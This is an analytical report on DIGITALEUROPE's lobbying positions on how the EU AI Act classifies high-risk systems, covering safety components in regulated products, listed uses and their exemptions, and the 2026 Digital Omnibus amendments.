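# DIGITALEUROPE's 2025 submission on high-risk classification under the EU AI Act

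## The rules, the consultation and DIGITALEUROPE's filing

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules are stricter for uses of AI that pose more risk. It bans a few practices and places light duties or none on most systems. Apart from the bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, and therefore who bears most of the cost of complying with the law.

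In June and July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for outside views on how its official guidelines should explain Article 6. DIGITALEUROPE, the digital technology industry's trade association in Brussels, reportedly filed a response.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

A system can become high-risk through the product it sits in or through the use its maker has in mind for it.

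Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by one of the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product (roughly, a part that protects people or property, or endangers them if it fails). Second, the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body, which is a check before sale that it meets the legal requirements. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

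The listed-use route, in Article 6(2), does not depend on product law. Annex III lists specific uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter is high-risk because sorting job applicants is on the list. Article 6(3) exempts systems that meet one of four conditions and do not profile people.

Both routes depend on the system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. Its instructions for use, sales and promotional material, public statements and technical documentation are the evidence of what it intends. So the same ranking software can be high-risk when a company sells it for sorting job applicants but not when the company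 sells it for sorting library catalogues. The Act calls customers' use of a system against the instructions "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside the intended purpose.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that providers assess for themselves whether a system is high-risk, without an advance ruling, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities. A customer can also legally become a provider, for example by changing the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk under Article 6. This is much of the reason companies that only buy AI also care about how high-risk systems are defined.

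The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, design it for human oversight, and make it adequately accurate and robust. The provider also needs a quality management system, a conformity assessment and a plan for monitoring the system after sale, and most listed uses must be registered in an EU database. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, also has duties. Public bodies and some companies must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it.

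### DIGITALEUROPE and its members' stake

DIGITALEUROPE says its membership represents more than 45,000 businesses that operate and invest in Europe. Large corporations and national trade associations belong to it directly, and the associations bring in their own members. It calls the businesses it represents "digitally transforming industries", a broader category than software firms. Makers of machines, medical equipment and vehicles also have an interest in its work.

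DIGITALEUROPE sorts its work into policy groups and asks members to rank the files. The annex to its 2025 member survey lists implementation of the AI Act under a data economy group, AI in healthcare and financial services under a second group, and the general framework for product law under a third. Classification is relevant to all three. The annex also shows the association consulting members before drafting a position paper on a planned cloud and AI law. DIGITALEUROPE is also a member of JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that writes the AI Act's harmonised standards. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply.

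The stakes for DIGITALEUROPE's members depend on what they make. For a manufacturer of machinery or medical devices, the high-risk class adds the Act's requirements to product safety law that already applies. In its *Q&A* (2026), a defence of its plans for regulated products dated 9 April 2026, the association warned that a manufacturer unable to find assessment bodies with the right designations could not legally sell its product in the EU. A software company with a recruitment or credit-scoring tool mainly faces paperwork, monitoring and possible inspection. DIGITALEUROPE has estimated that complying with the Act costs companies about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. The estimate comes from an interested party and covers the Act as a whole, not the effect of where Article 6 sets the boundary of the high-risk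 class.

Providers avoid these duties for every system that falls outside the high-risk class. DIGITALEUROPE's members also benefit from a clear boundary, even where it puts their products in the class, because they can then budget for compliance or change the product. The Commission justifies the rules by arguing that people turned down for a job or a public benefit often cannot find out why an AI system reached its result. When a system leaves the high-risk class, the people it affects lose the Act's safeguards against this problem.

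### The 2025 consultation

The legislators knew that Article 6 would be hard to apply from its text alone, so Article 6(5) required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026. The Commission first had to consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit. The guidelines had to come with a "comprehensive list of practical examples" of high-risk and non-high-risk systems, as Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines* quotes the provision. The deadline left companies six months before the rules for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026.

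To gather material the Commission ran a targeted consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025, in English only. The questionnaire survives in copies that respondents published, such as AIOTI's *Response Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk* (2025), from an industry alliance for connected devices. It had five parts:

1. The product route: what counts as a safety component, and how the rules work for each category of product in Annex I.
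2. The listed-use route: the uses in each of the eight areas of Annex III, and the exemptions.
3. General questions: the meaning of intended purpose, how it applies to general-purpose AI, and overlaps between the two routes.
4. The requirements for high-risk systems, and how duties divide between the companies along the supply chain.
5. Possible changes to the list in Annex III and to the banned practices in Article 5.

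Respondents answered the first two parts according to the interests they had declared, and the Commission asked everyone to answer the other three. It also pressed respondents for practical cases, which it needed for the list of examples. The fifth part went beyond interpretation by inviting respondents to name systems to add to the high-risk list or remove from it, as Drouard, Kurochkina and Singh explained to their law firm's clients in *European Commission launches public consultation on high-risk AI systems*.

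Several organisations published their answers online. AIOTI's is dated 14 July 2025. The software industry group BSA (2025) published its submission on 17 July, a day before the deadline, and argued that intended purpose must remain the deciding factor. The German Bar Association's *Position Paper on the targeted stakeholder consultation* (2025) appeared the same month. No public copy of DIGITALEUROPE's response has been found, so its date, its form, the parts it answered and its exact requests remain unknown.

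The association's position has to come from its other papers, and one of them is very close in time. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) bears the date 4 June 2025, two days before the consultation opened. In it the association asked the EU to:

- bring AI requirements for all Annex I products in through the existing product laws;
- start each high-risk requirement only 12 months after the matching harmonised standard appears;
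- widen the exemption for systems already on the market;
- abolish the registration of AI systems;
- replace the fundamental rights assessment with the data protection assessment that companies already know;
- end the authorities' access to source code.

In the June paper, DIGITALEUROPE requested changes to the law ahead of a legislative package, whereas the Commission's questionnaire was mostly about how to interpret the existing law. Only parts of the paper would therefore have been usable as answers. The most usable part is a footnote objecting that officials working on radio equipment and toys were treating cybersecurity components as safety components, and were assuming that outside assessment is mandatory even where the law permits an internal one. Both objections fall under the first part of the questionnaire. The paper offers almost nothing on the fifth part, since it proposes no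 additions to Annex III or deletions from it. The filing may still have addressed that part, because a trade association chooses different points when answering a questionnaire than when writing for legislators.

Two later papers show how DIGITALEUROPE's position developed. *AI omnibus* (2026), dated 16 February 2026, came seven months after the consultation closed and restated the main June requests. The *Q&A* came in April, almost nine months after the consultation closed, and covers only regulated products. Both respond to a legislative dispute that began after the consultation, so they are weaker evidence of what DIGITALEUROPE told the Commission in July 2025.

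### A missed deadline, a draft and new dates

The Commission missed its deadline for the guidelines. On 26 January 2026 Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general in its digital department, signalled that they would be late because they had to provide legal certainty. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* reports this and a spokesperson's explanation that officials were still incorporating feedback. The guidelines were then delayed again, which CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* counted as the second missed deadline.

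By then the Commission had already proposed postponing the high-risk rules themselves, in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. DIGITALEUROPE argued for delay because the guidelines and standards were missing and the national authorities were not fully set up. It wanted the postponement in a separate, fast-track law because it feared that legislators rushing to meet the August deadline would pass the rest of the bill without improving it. It also objected to a clause that would have let the Commission bring the rules forward once it judged that enough support was available, and asked for December 2027 and August 2028 as the default dates.

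The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, three and a half months late. It later extended the deadline for comments from 23 June to 23 July. The day after the consultation closed, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* business groups' complaint that the draft left legal uncertainty and risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026.

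The Omnibus was finished before the guidelines. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the rules for listed uses would have begun to apply. The legislators' stated reason was that late standards and the slow start of national authorities and assessment bodies had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

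| | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

DIGITALEUROPE had asked for these dates, but they were also the defaults in the Commission's proposal, so they are weak evidence of the association's influence. It also did not get the separate law. Its earlier request, to make the start date depend on when the standards were ready, would have protected companies more than fixed dates do. The October 2026 update of the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in preparation. Under DIGITALEUROPE's 12-month criterion, the standards for listed uses needed to be published by 2 December 2026.

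The final guidelines will not be legally binding. The Commission wrote in the draft that only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the Act, and a company may disagree with an example and defend its own reading. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* points out that the text strongly indicates how the Commission will judge a case, and that national authorities are expected to follow it. Few providers will lightly contest a "high-risk" example that matches their product, because they would be disagreeing with the authority that inspects it.

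Guidelines can explain Article 6 but cannot change it. The Commission can separately amend the list in Annex III and the exemption conditions, subject to requirements in the Act. Any further change, such as DIGITALEUROPE's plan for Annex I, needs the approval of Parliament and the Council. The association's narrower complaint, about which components count as safety components, could succeed through either a more favourable interpretation in the guidelines or a new definition in the Act.

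## AI inside regulated products: safety components and outside assessment

Article 6(1) applies to AI built into a product and to AI sold separately, for example as an add-on. Under condition (a), the provider must intend the system as a safety component of an Annex I product, or the system must itself be such a product. Under condition (b), the product must be one that "is required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment". This wording comes from the current text, which the law firm Osborne Clarke marked up in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

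Annex I includes the EU's laws on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. Industry and the Commission disagree about which parts of these products count as safety components, and about whether a law "requires" outside assessment when it allows the manufacturer to do the assessment alone. DIGITALEUROPE also demanded a larger change, moving the Act's requirements for all these products into the product laws.

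### What counts as a safety component

Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. Manufacturers largely control whether a component meets the first test, because they decide what a system is for and write the manual. They have much less control over the second, which depends on what the product does when the AI fails or malfunctions.

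In its June 2025 paper, DIGITALEUROPE warned that sectoral authorities might extend the high-risk duties to systems "based solely on hypothetical impacts on product performance". It asked the EU to clarify that only safety components "in the strict sense" count, but did not define the phrase. The worry is reasonable, since an engineer can connect almost any software fault to an accident through a long enough chain of events.

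The European Commission kept both tests in the draft but limited them. Under paragraphs 35 to 37, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Examples include predicting when a safety-related part will wear out and stopping a machine from starting when it behaves abnormally. Improving performance, comfort or billing is not a safety function.

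A system built for efficiency can still be a safety component under the failure test. In paragraph 43, the Commission gives the example of AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance, which qualifies if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, an explosion or a fire. AI that schedules heating around a family's habits does not qualify, because a fault would only cause discomfort or a higher bill. Paragraph 39 requires the danger to be more than a theoretical possibility, which addresses part of DIGITALEUROPE's complaint. The Commission also expects most AI in washing machines, refrigerators and televisions not to be safety components (paragraph 48).

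DIGITALEUROPE had less success with cybersecurity components, which it wanted excluded. The Commission wrote in paragraph 38 that they can be safety components when their failure could endanger people or property. Recital 55 of the Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, but the Commission reads that exclusion as limited to critical infrastructure. The Commission gives no example of a cybersecurity component that is or is not a safety component, so manufacturers of connected products still have to guess how direct the danger must be.

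The 2026 amendment then changed the Act itself, adding a definition of "safety function" that closely matches the Commission's. The European Parliament and Council conceded in recital 7 that the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Article 6(1b) brings back any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety".

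Companies gained less from these changes than the new wording suggests. The Commission stated in its 2026 questionnaire, which BSA reproduced in its submission, that the draft already considers the changed definition. The main gain is that the exclusion for comfort and efficiency functions is now binding law. A smaller gain may come from the verb, since the legislators wrote "would endanger" where the Commission wrote "could endanger" in paragraph 38. Article 6(1b) also leaves out damage to property, although the definition in Article 3(14) still includes it. The Commission will have to address both differences in the final guidelines.

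### When the law "requires" outside assessment

EU product law has standard assessment procedures, called modules A to H. Under Module A, the manufacturer assesses its own product. Nearly all the other modules involve a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. Some products must go to a notified body, and for some others the manufacturer may use Module A freely. The dispute concerns products for which the manufacturer may use Module A only if it applies harmonised standards covering all the relevant health and safety requirements. The Commission finds such cases in the laws on toys, machinery and radio equipment (paragraph 56).

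Like DIGITALEUROPE, many businesses had assumed that a product assessed under Module A does not meet condition (b), according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*. This reading follows the ordinary meaning of "required". It also fits the purpose of condition (b), which relies on the judgement of risk that legislators made in the product laws. If they let a manufacturer assess a product alone, they presumably did not consider it among the most dangerous.

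The Commission rejected this reading in paragraphs 57 to 59. Its test is whether the product faces "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" before sale because of its possible effect on public interests such as health and safety. Assessment by a notified body meets the test, and so does internal control with compulsory harmonised standards. The Commission argues that manufacturers may choose their assessment procedure but not their risk class. It cites recital 15 of the 2025 Toy Safety Regulation, in which the legislators took this position on toys.

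The words "enhanced regulatory scrutiny" do not appear in Article 6(1), and a recital about toys cannot settle the law on machines. Article 43(3) of the Act gives the Commission a better argument. It allows a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI to keep the standards-based internal procedure if it also applies standards or "common specifications" (substitute rules written by the Commission) covering the Act's own requirements. If products eligible for the internal procedure were never high-risk, this rule would apply to almost nothing. DIGITALEUROPE assumed that such products are high-risk in its April 2026 *Q&A*, when it complained that Article 43(3) would push self-certifying manufacturers into outside assessment.

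The amendment makes the industry reading even harder to defend. In recital 20, the legislators discuss products that contain high-risk AI but still keep the option of internal assessment. In Article 43(3), they also assured manufacturers that a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige them to use a notified body. This assurance has little practical value until the missing AI standards or common specifications exist. In its June 2025 paper, DIGITALEUROPE had asked the EU to abolish common specifications, arguing that they discourage work on standards. Without common specifications, manufacturers could keep internal assessment only by using standards.

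AI in radio equipment may be classified as high-risk less often than the Commission's general test implies. The Commission notes in a footnote that, for the safety requirements of the radio equipment law, manufacturers can use Module A without applying harmonised standards. Under the new Article 6(1c), outside assessment does not count when the law requires it solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference with the radio spectrum. Together, these points suggest that much radio equipment does not meet condition (b), even if it contains a safety component. The Commission has not drawn this conclusion, and in its smart thermostat example (paragraph 49) it discusses only whether the AI is a safety component.

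The Commission's example of a robot cell shows what depends on the dispute. In paragraph 45 it describes a computer vision system that detects a person in the cell and slows or stops the robot to prevent injury. Suppose that the Machinery Regulation lets the manufacturer use Module A if it applies harmonised standards:

| | Industry reading | Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Safety component? | Yes, its purpose is to prevent injury | Yes, for the same reason |
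| (b) Outside assessment required? | No, the manufacturer may assess alone | Yes, compulsory standards are equivalent scrutiny |
| Result | Not high-risk | High-risk |

If the law required a notified body to assess this system, the system would be high-risk on both readings. If the company sold the camera only for counting finished parts, and a fault could not hurt anyone, the camera would not meet condition (a), so the assessment procedure would not matter.

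### The plan to merge the two halves of Annex I

Classification has different consequences in the two sections of Annex I. In Section A, which in 2025 included machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, the Act's requirements apply directly alongside the product law. In Section B, which includes cars and aircraft, they take effect only once the Commission has written them into the product law. In June 2025, DIGITALEUROPE proposed merging the sections and using the Section B method for all the products they cover. It also wanted a guarantee that the sectoral rules would not go beyond the Act.

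DIGITALEUROPE repeated the request on 12 March 2026 in its *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*. It counted 48 associations as signatories, including those of carmakers, medical technology firms and the rail industry. Outside the trade associations, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) also proposed moving from the Section A model to the Section B model in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung.

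The argument is strongest for medical devices. Manufacturers already carry out risk management, quality management, clinical evaluation and monitoring after sale under EU medical device law. The AI Act adds its own versions of several of these duties, in different terms. A software update may count as a "substantial modification" under the Act but not as a "significant change" under device law, or the reverse, so manufacturers must analyse each update twice. Assessors are also scarce. DIGITALEUROPE cites an estimate from Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, that only about 20 of 44 such bodies plan to seek designation under the AI Act.

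DIGITALEUROPE overstates parts of this case. Early in the *Q&A* it claims that manufacturers must run two conformity assessments that "cannot be merged into one". Later it acknowledges that Article 43(3) makes the AI requirements part of the sectoral assessment, and limits its complaint to duplicated content, too few assessors and missing standards. It also contrasts medical device law, which allows a risk if the medical benefit justifies it, with the AI Act, which it says requires risk to be as low as technically feasible. But Article 9(5) of the Act allows residual risk that the provider judges acceptable, so the two approaches are closer than DIGITALEUROPE suggests.

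DIGITALEUROPE's most concrete evidence is a product that never reached the market. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), by the association's director general, describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals triggered the safety light barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but abandoned it after looking at the Act's requirements. This is a real loss if the account is complete, though it is one anonymous case. One of the listed burdens, the data protection impact assessment, comes from the EU's data protection law and would remain after a merger. The camera could also mistake a worker for an animal, and legislators wanted someone to check systems with that kind of risk.

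### What compliance would cost

DIGITALEUROPE's lower figure for a single company comes from a 2021 study for the Commission. A small or medium-sized company developing a high-risk system could pay up to €319,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

The higher figure, €600,000 in initial costs, is based on a 2025 study by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. *Making digital regulation work* reports that the researchers interviewed 23 AI providers, including the defence company Helsing and the model developer Mistral. Their costs may be a poor guide to those of a machine builder with 50 employees. Bonefeld-Dahl's own reference breaks the sum down into €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. At least half of the "initial" cost is therefore annual, and adding another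 €150,000 a year probably counts some of it twice. The claim that small companies would lose 30–40% of their profits depends on this higher figure.

DIGITALEUROPE's headline estimate is a cost of €31 billion over five years for 2.2 million European manufacturers. It attributes the figure to "Commission methodology" but does not show the calculation. A company paying €600,000 at the start and €150,000 a year would spend €1.35 million in five years, so €31 billion corresponds to about 23,000 such companies, or 1% of the total. That share is plausible, but DIGITALEUROPE does not say whether it assumed it. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the association's estimate of €3.3 billion a year for the whole Act, or €16.5 billion over five years. One-off costs might explain some of the difference.

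In 2021 another group, the CDI, extrapolated a cost of more than €30 billion by 2025 from the same Commission study. CEPS (2021), the think tank whose researchers had worked on the study, called that extrapolation "factually incorrect". DIGITALEUROPE may not have made the same mistake, but without a published calculation, the €31 billion total is a weak basis for policy, and the individual company figures are more useful.

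### Objections to the merger

Certification bodies, trade unions and civil society groups opposed the merger, and DIGITALEUROPE summarised their objections in the *Q&A* to rebut them. TÜV AI.Lab, part of the certification industry, found that 11 of the 12 laws in Section A contain no requirements specific to AI. It concluded that moving these laws to Section B would in effect exempt the products. The TIC Council, representing testing and inspection companies, warned of a regulatory gap of five to ten years. The German trade union confederation DGB feared that people working alongside machines would lose protection. On 7 April 2026, 32 organisations, including the consumer group BEUC and associations of doctors and hospitals, made a similar argument in an open letter.

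DIGITALEUROPE replied that TÜV AI.Lab had described the laws as they stood, and that the merger would change them. It said the Commission could add the AI requirements through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation much faster than amending twelve laws. Because the high-risk rules were being postponed anyway, it said, the extra delay would be "negligible". It also pointed out that certification companies earn money from outside assessments. But DIGITALEUROPE's members would save money by avoiding those assessments, so neither side's financial interest shows who is right.

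The critics' main point still holds after this reply, because a merger preserves protection only if someone has to write the new requirements by a fixed date. In April 2026 DIGITALEUROPE insisted that all high-risk obligations would remain. Yet in June 2025 it had proposed that the Commission introduce AI requirements "when necessary", and in March 2026 Bonefeld-Dahl wrote about adjusting the product laws "if necessary". Under that wording the Commission could have left a product law unchanged.

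### What the legislators decided

Parliament adopted the merger as its negotiating position on 26 March 2026, but the final law moved only machinery to Section B. This makes the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. Article 6(1) still determines which AI in machinery is high-risk, so the dispute over the robot cell continues.

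The legislators closed the gap that critics feared for machinery. The Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk rules start for other regulated products. These requirements must reflect the Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers, including employers. The DGB's concern about workers therefore has some basis, although employers remain subject to other workplace law.

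Medical devices, radio equipment, toys and lifts stay in Section A. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate bill that would move medical devices to Section B, but the amendment did not do so. Instead, the legislators addressed overlapping requirements and the shortage of assessors within Section A. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already protects people at least as well as the Act, so that manufacturers can skip the matching AI requirements. Existing notified bodies that have passed a competence check may assess high-risk AI before they obtain a separate designation, but they must apply for it by 28 January 2028. How much duplication this removes depends mainly on how broadly the Commission defines equivalent protection.

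| DIGITALEUROPE's request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use the Section B method for all of Annex I | Partly accepted | Only machinery moved; other products may get relief from overlapping duties |
| Bar sectoral rules from going beyond the Act | Not addressed | The machinery clause demands protection "consistent" with the Act but sets no explicit ceiling |
| Count only safety components "in the strict sense" | Partly accepted | Comfort and efficiency functions are out, unless a failure would be dangerous |
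| Keep cybersecurity components out of the definition | Refused | The draft includes them when their failure could endanger people or property |
| Treat outside assessment as optional where the law allows internal assessment | Refused for products with compulsory standards | The draft makes AI safety components in these products high-risk, though the manufacturer may still assess alone if it also applies AI standards |

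## Listed uses, general-purpose systems and exemptions

Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers usually isn't covered by the product laws in Annex I, so its classification depends on Annex III. That annex covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within these areas can be high-risk, so much of the AI in a school or a personnel department is not. The European Commission calls the list exhaustive in paragraph 65 of its draft guidelines.

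### DIGITALEUROPE's requests

DIGITALEUROPE made no request about listed uses in its June 2025 paper. Its most detailed statement on the subject is *AI Act trilogues*, dated 16 October 2023, when Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act. The requests in that paper are a good guide to the association's preferences, but they are weak evidence of what it told the Commission in 2025.

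DIGITALEUROPE wanted a system with a listed use to be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system would also have to make decisions on its own, or inform them so directly that it materially influenced them and reduced a person's autonomy in deciding. Parliament had proposed that providers who saw no significant risk should notify the authorities, who could object within three months. DIGITALEUROPE thought authorities might receive hundreds of notifications a month, with delays of up to a year. It proposed instead that providers document their assessment and show it to the authorities on request.

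DIGITALEUROPE accepted credit scoring as high-risk but considered fraud scoring less risky. It opposed listing recommender systems, which choose what people see online, and AI meant to influence elections as high-risk, because the Digital Services Act already requires platforms to manage such risks. It wanted the law to regulate emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it broadly. It also welcomed an exemption for one-to-one verification, which only checks that people are who they claim to be.

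The final 2024 Act met some of these wishes. Annex III excludes financial fraud detection from the credit-scoring entry and one-to-one verification from the entry on remote biometric identification. It does not list recommender systems as such, but does list AI meant to influence elections. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and lists the remaining uses of emotion recognition as high-risk.

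DIGITALEUROPE asked the legislators not to treat all general-purpose systems, which have no fixed purpose, as high-risk. It argued that the organisations deploying these systems are best placed to meet the Act's requirements, because many risks arise only in a specific use. Developers would support them with documentation. DIGITALEUROPE has no known public position on how to classify AI agents or systems made of several linked components.

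### Intended purpose and the protection of rights

In the 2025 consultation, BSA defended the intended-purpose test on behalf of business software companies, which sell many products that customers adapt to their own work. It warned that vague definitions could put common, low-risk business tools in the high-risk category. It also argued that treating all flexible or multi-use AI as inherently high-risk would create unnecessary compliance work and legal uncertainty.

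Civil society groups had the opposite worry, that some systems would be regulated too lightly. Liberties (2025), a civil liberties organisation, asked the Commission to confirm that the high-risk category does not undermine the bans in Article 5 on certain uses of remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Without that assurance, a company could present a banned practice as a high-risk use that is lawful if it meets extra requirements.

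These requests concern different boundaries, so the Commission could have met both. It told Liberties clearly that a system meeting all the conditions of a ban is unlawful, whatever its risk class (paragraph 126), and that a high-risk classification does not make a use lawful under other EU or national law (paragraph 121). It gave BSA an explicit statement that intended purpose decides classification, but then defined that purpose broadly for general-purpose systems.

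### What a general-purpose provider must exclude

Under paragraph 12, the European Commission looks at everything the provider publishes about a system, including instructions, contracts, usage policies, marketing and technical documentation. If this material presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission deems the intended purpose to include those uses, particularly where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". The limits must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the material, so a clause in the terms of service that forbids use in recruitment does not help a provider whose advertisements show the system screening CVs.

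The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. It notes that many providers explicitly promote their systems for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public sector decisions. Those providers would have to stop promoting those uses or accept the high-risk duties.

BSA's sharpest objection, made in September 2026, is that paragraphs 11 and 12 of the draft guidelines turn the Act's purpose test into a capability test (*Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). A general-purpose system can do many things, and no provider can technically block every foreseeable high-risk use.

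BSA overstates what the Commission demands. Paragraph 12 covers the uses a provider describes and promotes, and doesn't require the provider to make all other uses impossible. BSA has a better case against the words "reasonably foreseeable", because the Act uses them for misuse outside the intended purpose, which makes them a confusing guide to what that purpose includes. BSA wants the Commission to delete the sentence containing them, which would remove the confusion but not the presumption, since that comes from the previous sentence.

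The presumption also affects who has to comply. A customer that gives a system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider only if the system was not already high-risk (Article 25(1)(c)). An employer that uses a system to rank applicants therefore takes on the provider's duties if the developer has consistently excluded recruitment, but if the developer has left recruitment open, the developer has those duties from the start. DIGITALEUROPE prefers to place the main duties on deployers, which happens only where developers exclude high-risk uses.

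In its July response, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), BSA requests examples of contract terms and documentation that would be sufficient. The request is reasonable, because the Commission gives no such example in its chapter on general principles and companies need to know how much of their sales material they must rewrite.

### The four exemptions

The Commission reads the four conditions of Article 6(3) narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights (paragraph 88). A system needs to meet only one of them.

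| Condition | Example that may qualify | What does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring, ranking or labelling material "useful" or "less useful" (paragraph 93) |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging errors in finished work | Producing a substantially different solution (paragraph 96) |
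| (c) Detecting decision patterns or deviations from them | Checking completed benefit decisions for inconsistencies | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment (paragraph 101) |
| (d) Preparatory task | Giving an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome or evaluating the specific case (paragraph 108) |

Condition (c) leaves the most room for AI to affect a decision. A system may flag a completed decision that differs from earlier ones, and a person may then change it, but only after properly reviewing both the alert and the evidence behind the original decision.

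The Commission also rules out any separate assessment of significant risk, so a provider whose system meets none of the four conditions cannot argue that it is harmless anyway. This goes against the first half of DIGITALEUROPE's 2023 test. But the second half, material influence on decisions, is part of Article 6(3), and the Commission uses it to interpret all four conditions. BSA wants an objective threshold for such influence that would exclude standard summarising tools. The current wording gives companies little guidance on summaries that omit something important.

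Human involvement counts for less than DIGITALEUROPE wanted. Under paragraphs 70 and 71, it can help to show that a system's task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. But a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to approve the output. The Commission illustrates the reason with an employment agency whose caseworkers make the referrals but may rely heavily on the system's rankings when they have many applications to process. The drawback is that the classification does not take into account whether an employer's staff examine every application carefully.

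### Profiling

A system with a listed use cannot be exempt if it profiles people. The Act borrows its definition of profiling from EU data protection law. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about an individual, such as their work performance, health, reliability or behaviour (paragraphs 110 and 111). Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or judgement about them.

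A listed system that profiles people is high-risk even if the people it profiles are not the ones affected by the decision. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for deviations from a company's past hiring patterns and, in doing so, evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Condition (c) could otherwise exempt the system, but it stays high-risk because this evaluation is profiling (paragraph 112). Since many listed uses consist of evaluating people, the exemptions will mostly help tools that handle documents or check procedures.

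### Documenting and registering an exempted system

Before selling an exempted system or putting it into service, providers must document its intended purpose, why it falls under a listed use, which condition for exemption it meets and why, and why it does not profile people (paragraph 115). They must also register it in the EU database. An authority can reassess the system under Article 80, order corrections, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

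BSA asked for a transition period in which authorities would not treat good-faith mistakes as circumvention. Paragraph 117 already links the penalty to an intention to circumvent, but the Commission does not explain how an authority would distinguish that intention from an honest disagreement.

DIGITALEUROPE accepted the documentation duty for exempted systems but opposed the duty to register them. In June 2025 it argued that listing these systems in a database built for high-risk AI gives the false impression that all the high-risk duties apply to them. It also warned that the entries would give malicious actors information about sensitive uses, and that separate national databases for critical infrastructure would add insecure systems.

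Under the 2026 amendment, providers of exempted systems must still register them, document their assessment and give it to national authorities on request. In recital 22, the European Parliament and Council call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they reduce the information that these providers must submit.

The legislators had the better argument on the principle. An authority can request an assessment only if it knows the system exists, and the provider has little reason to volunteer that its exemption is doubtful. A clear label in the database would correct the false impression. DIGITALEUROPE's security concern is more serious, but it is a reason to restrict access to sensitive entries and protect them well, not to abolish the register.

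### A recruitment tool, step by step

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that uses a trained model to sort incoming CVs by file type, telling scans, forms and text documents apart. The trained model matters because a program that followed a fixed rule about file extensions would probably not be an AI system.

Annex III lists AI for analysing and filtering job applications, and the Commission reads this entry broadly. But it says in paragraph 253 that purely descriptive analysis, such as converting file formats, may be a preparatory task under condition (d). Sorting files into fixed categories can also be a narrow procedural task under condition (a). The tool does not evaluate applicants, so it does not profile them. It is therefore not high-risk, but the company must document its reasoning and register the tool.

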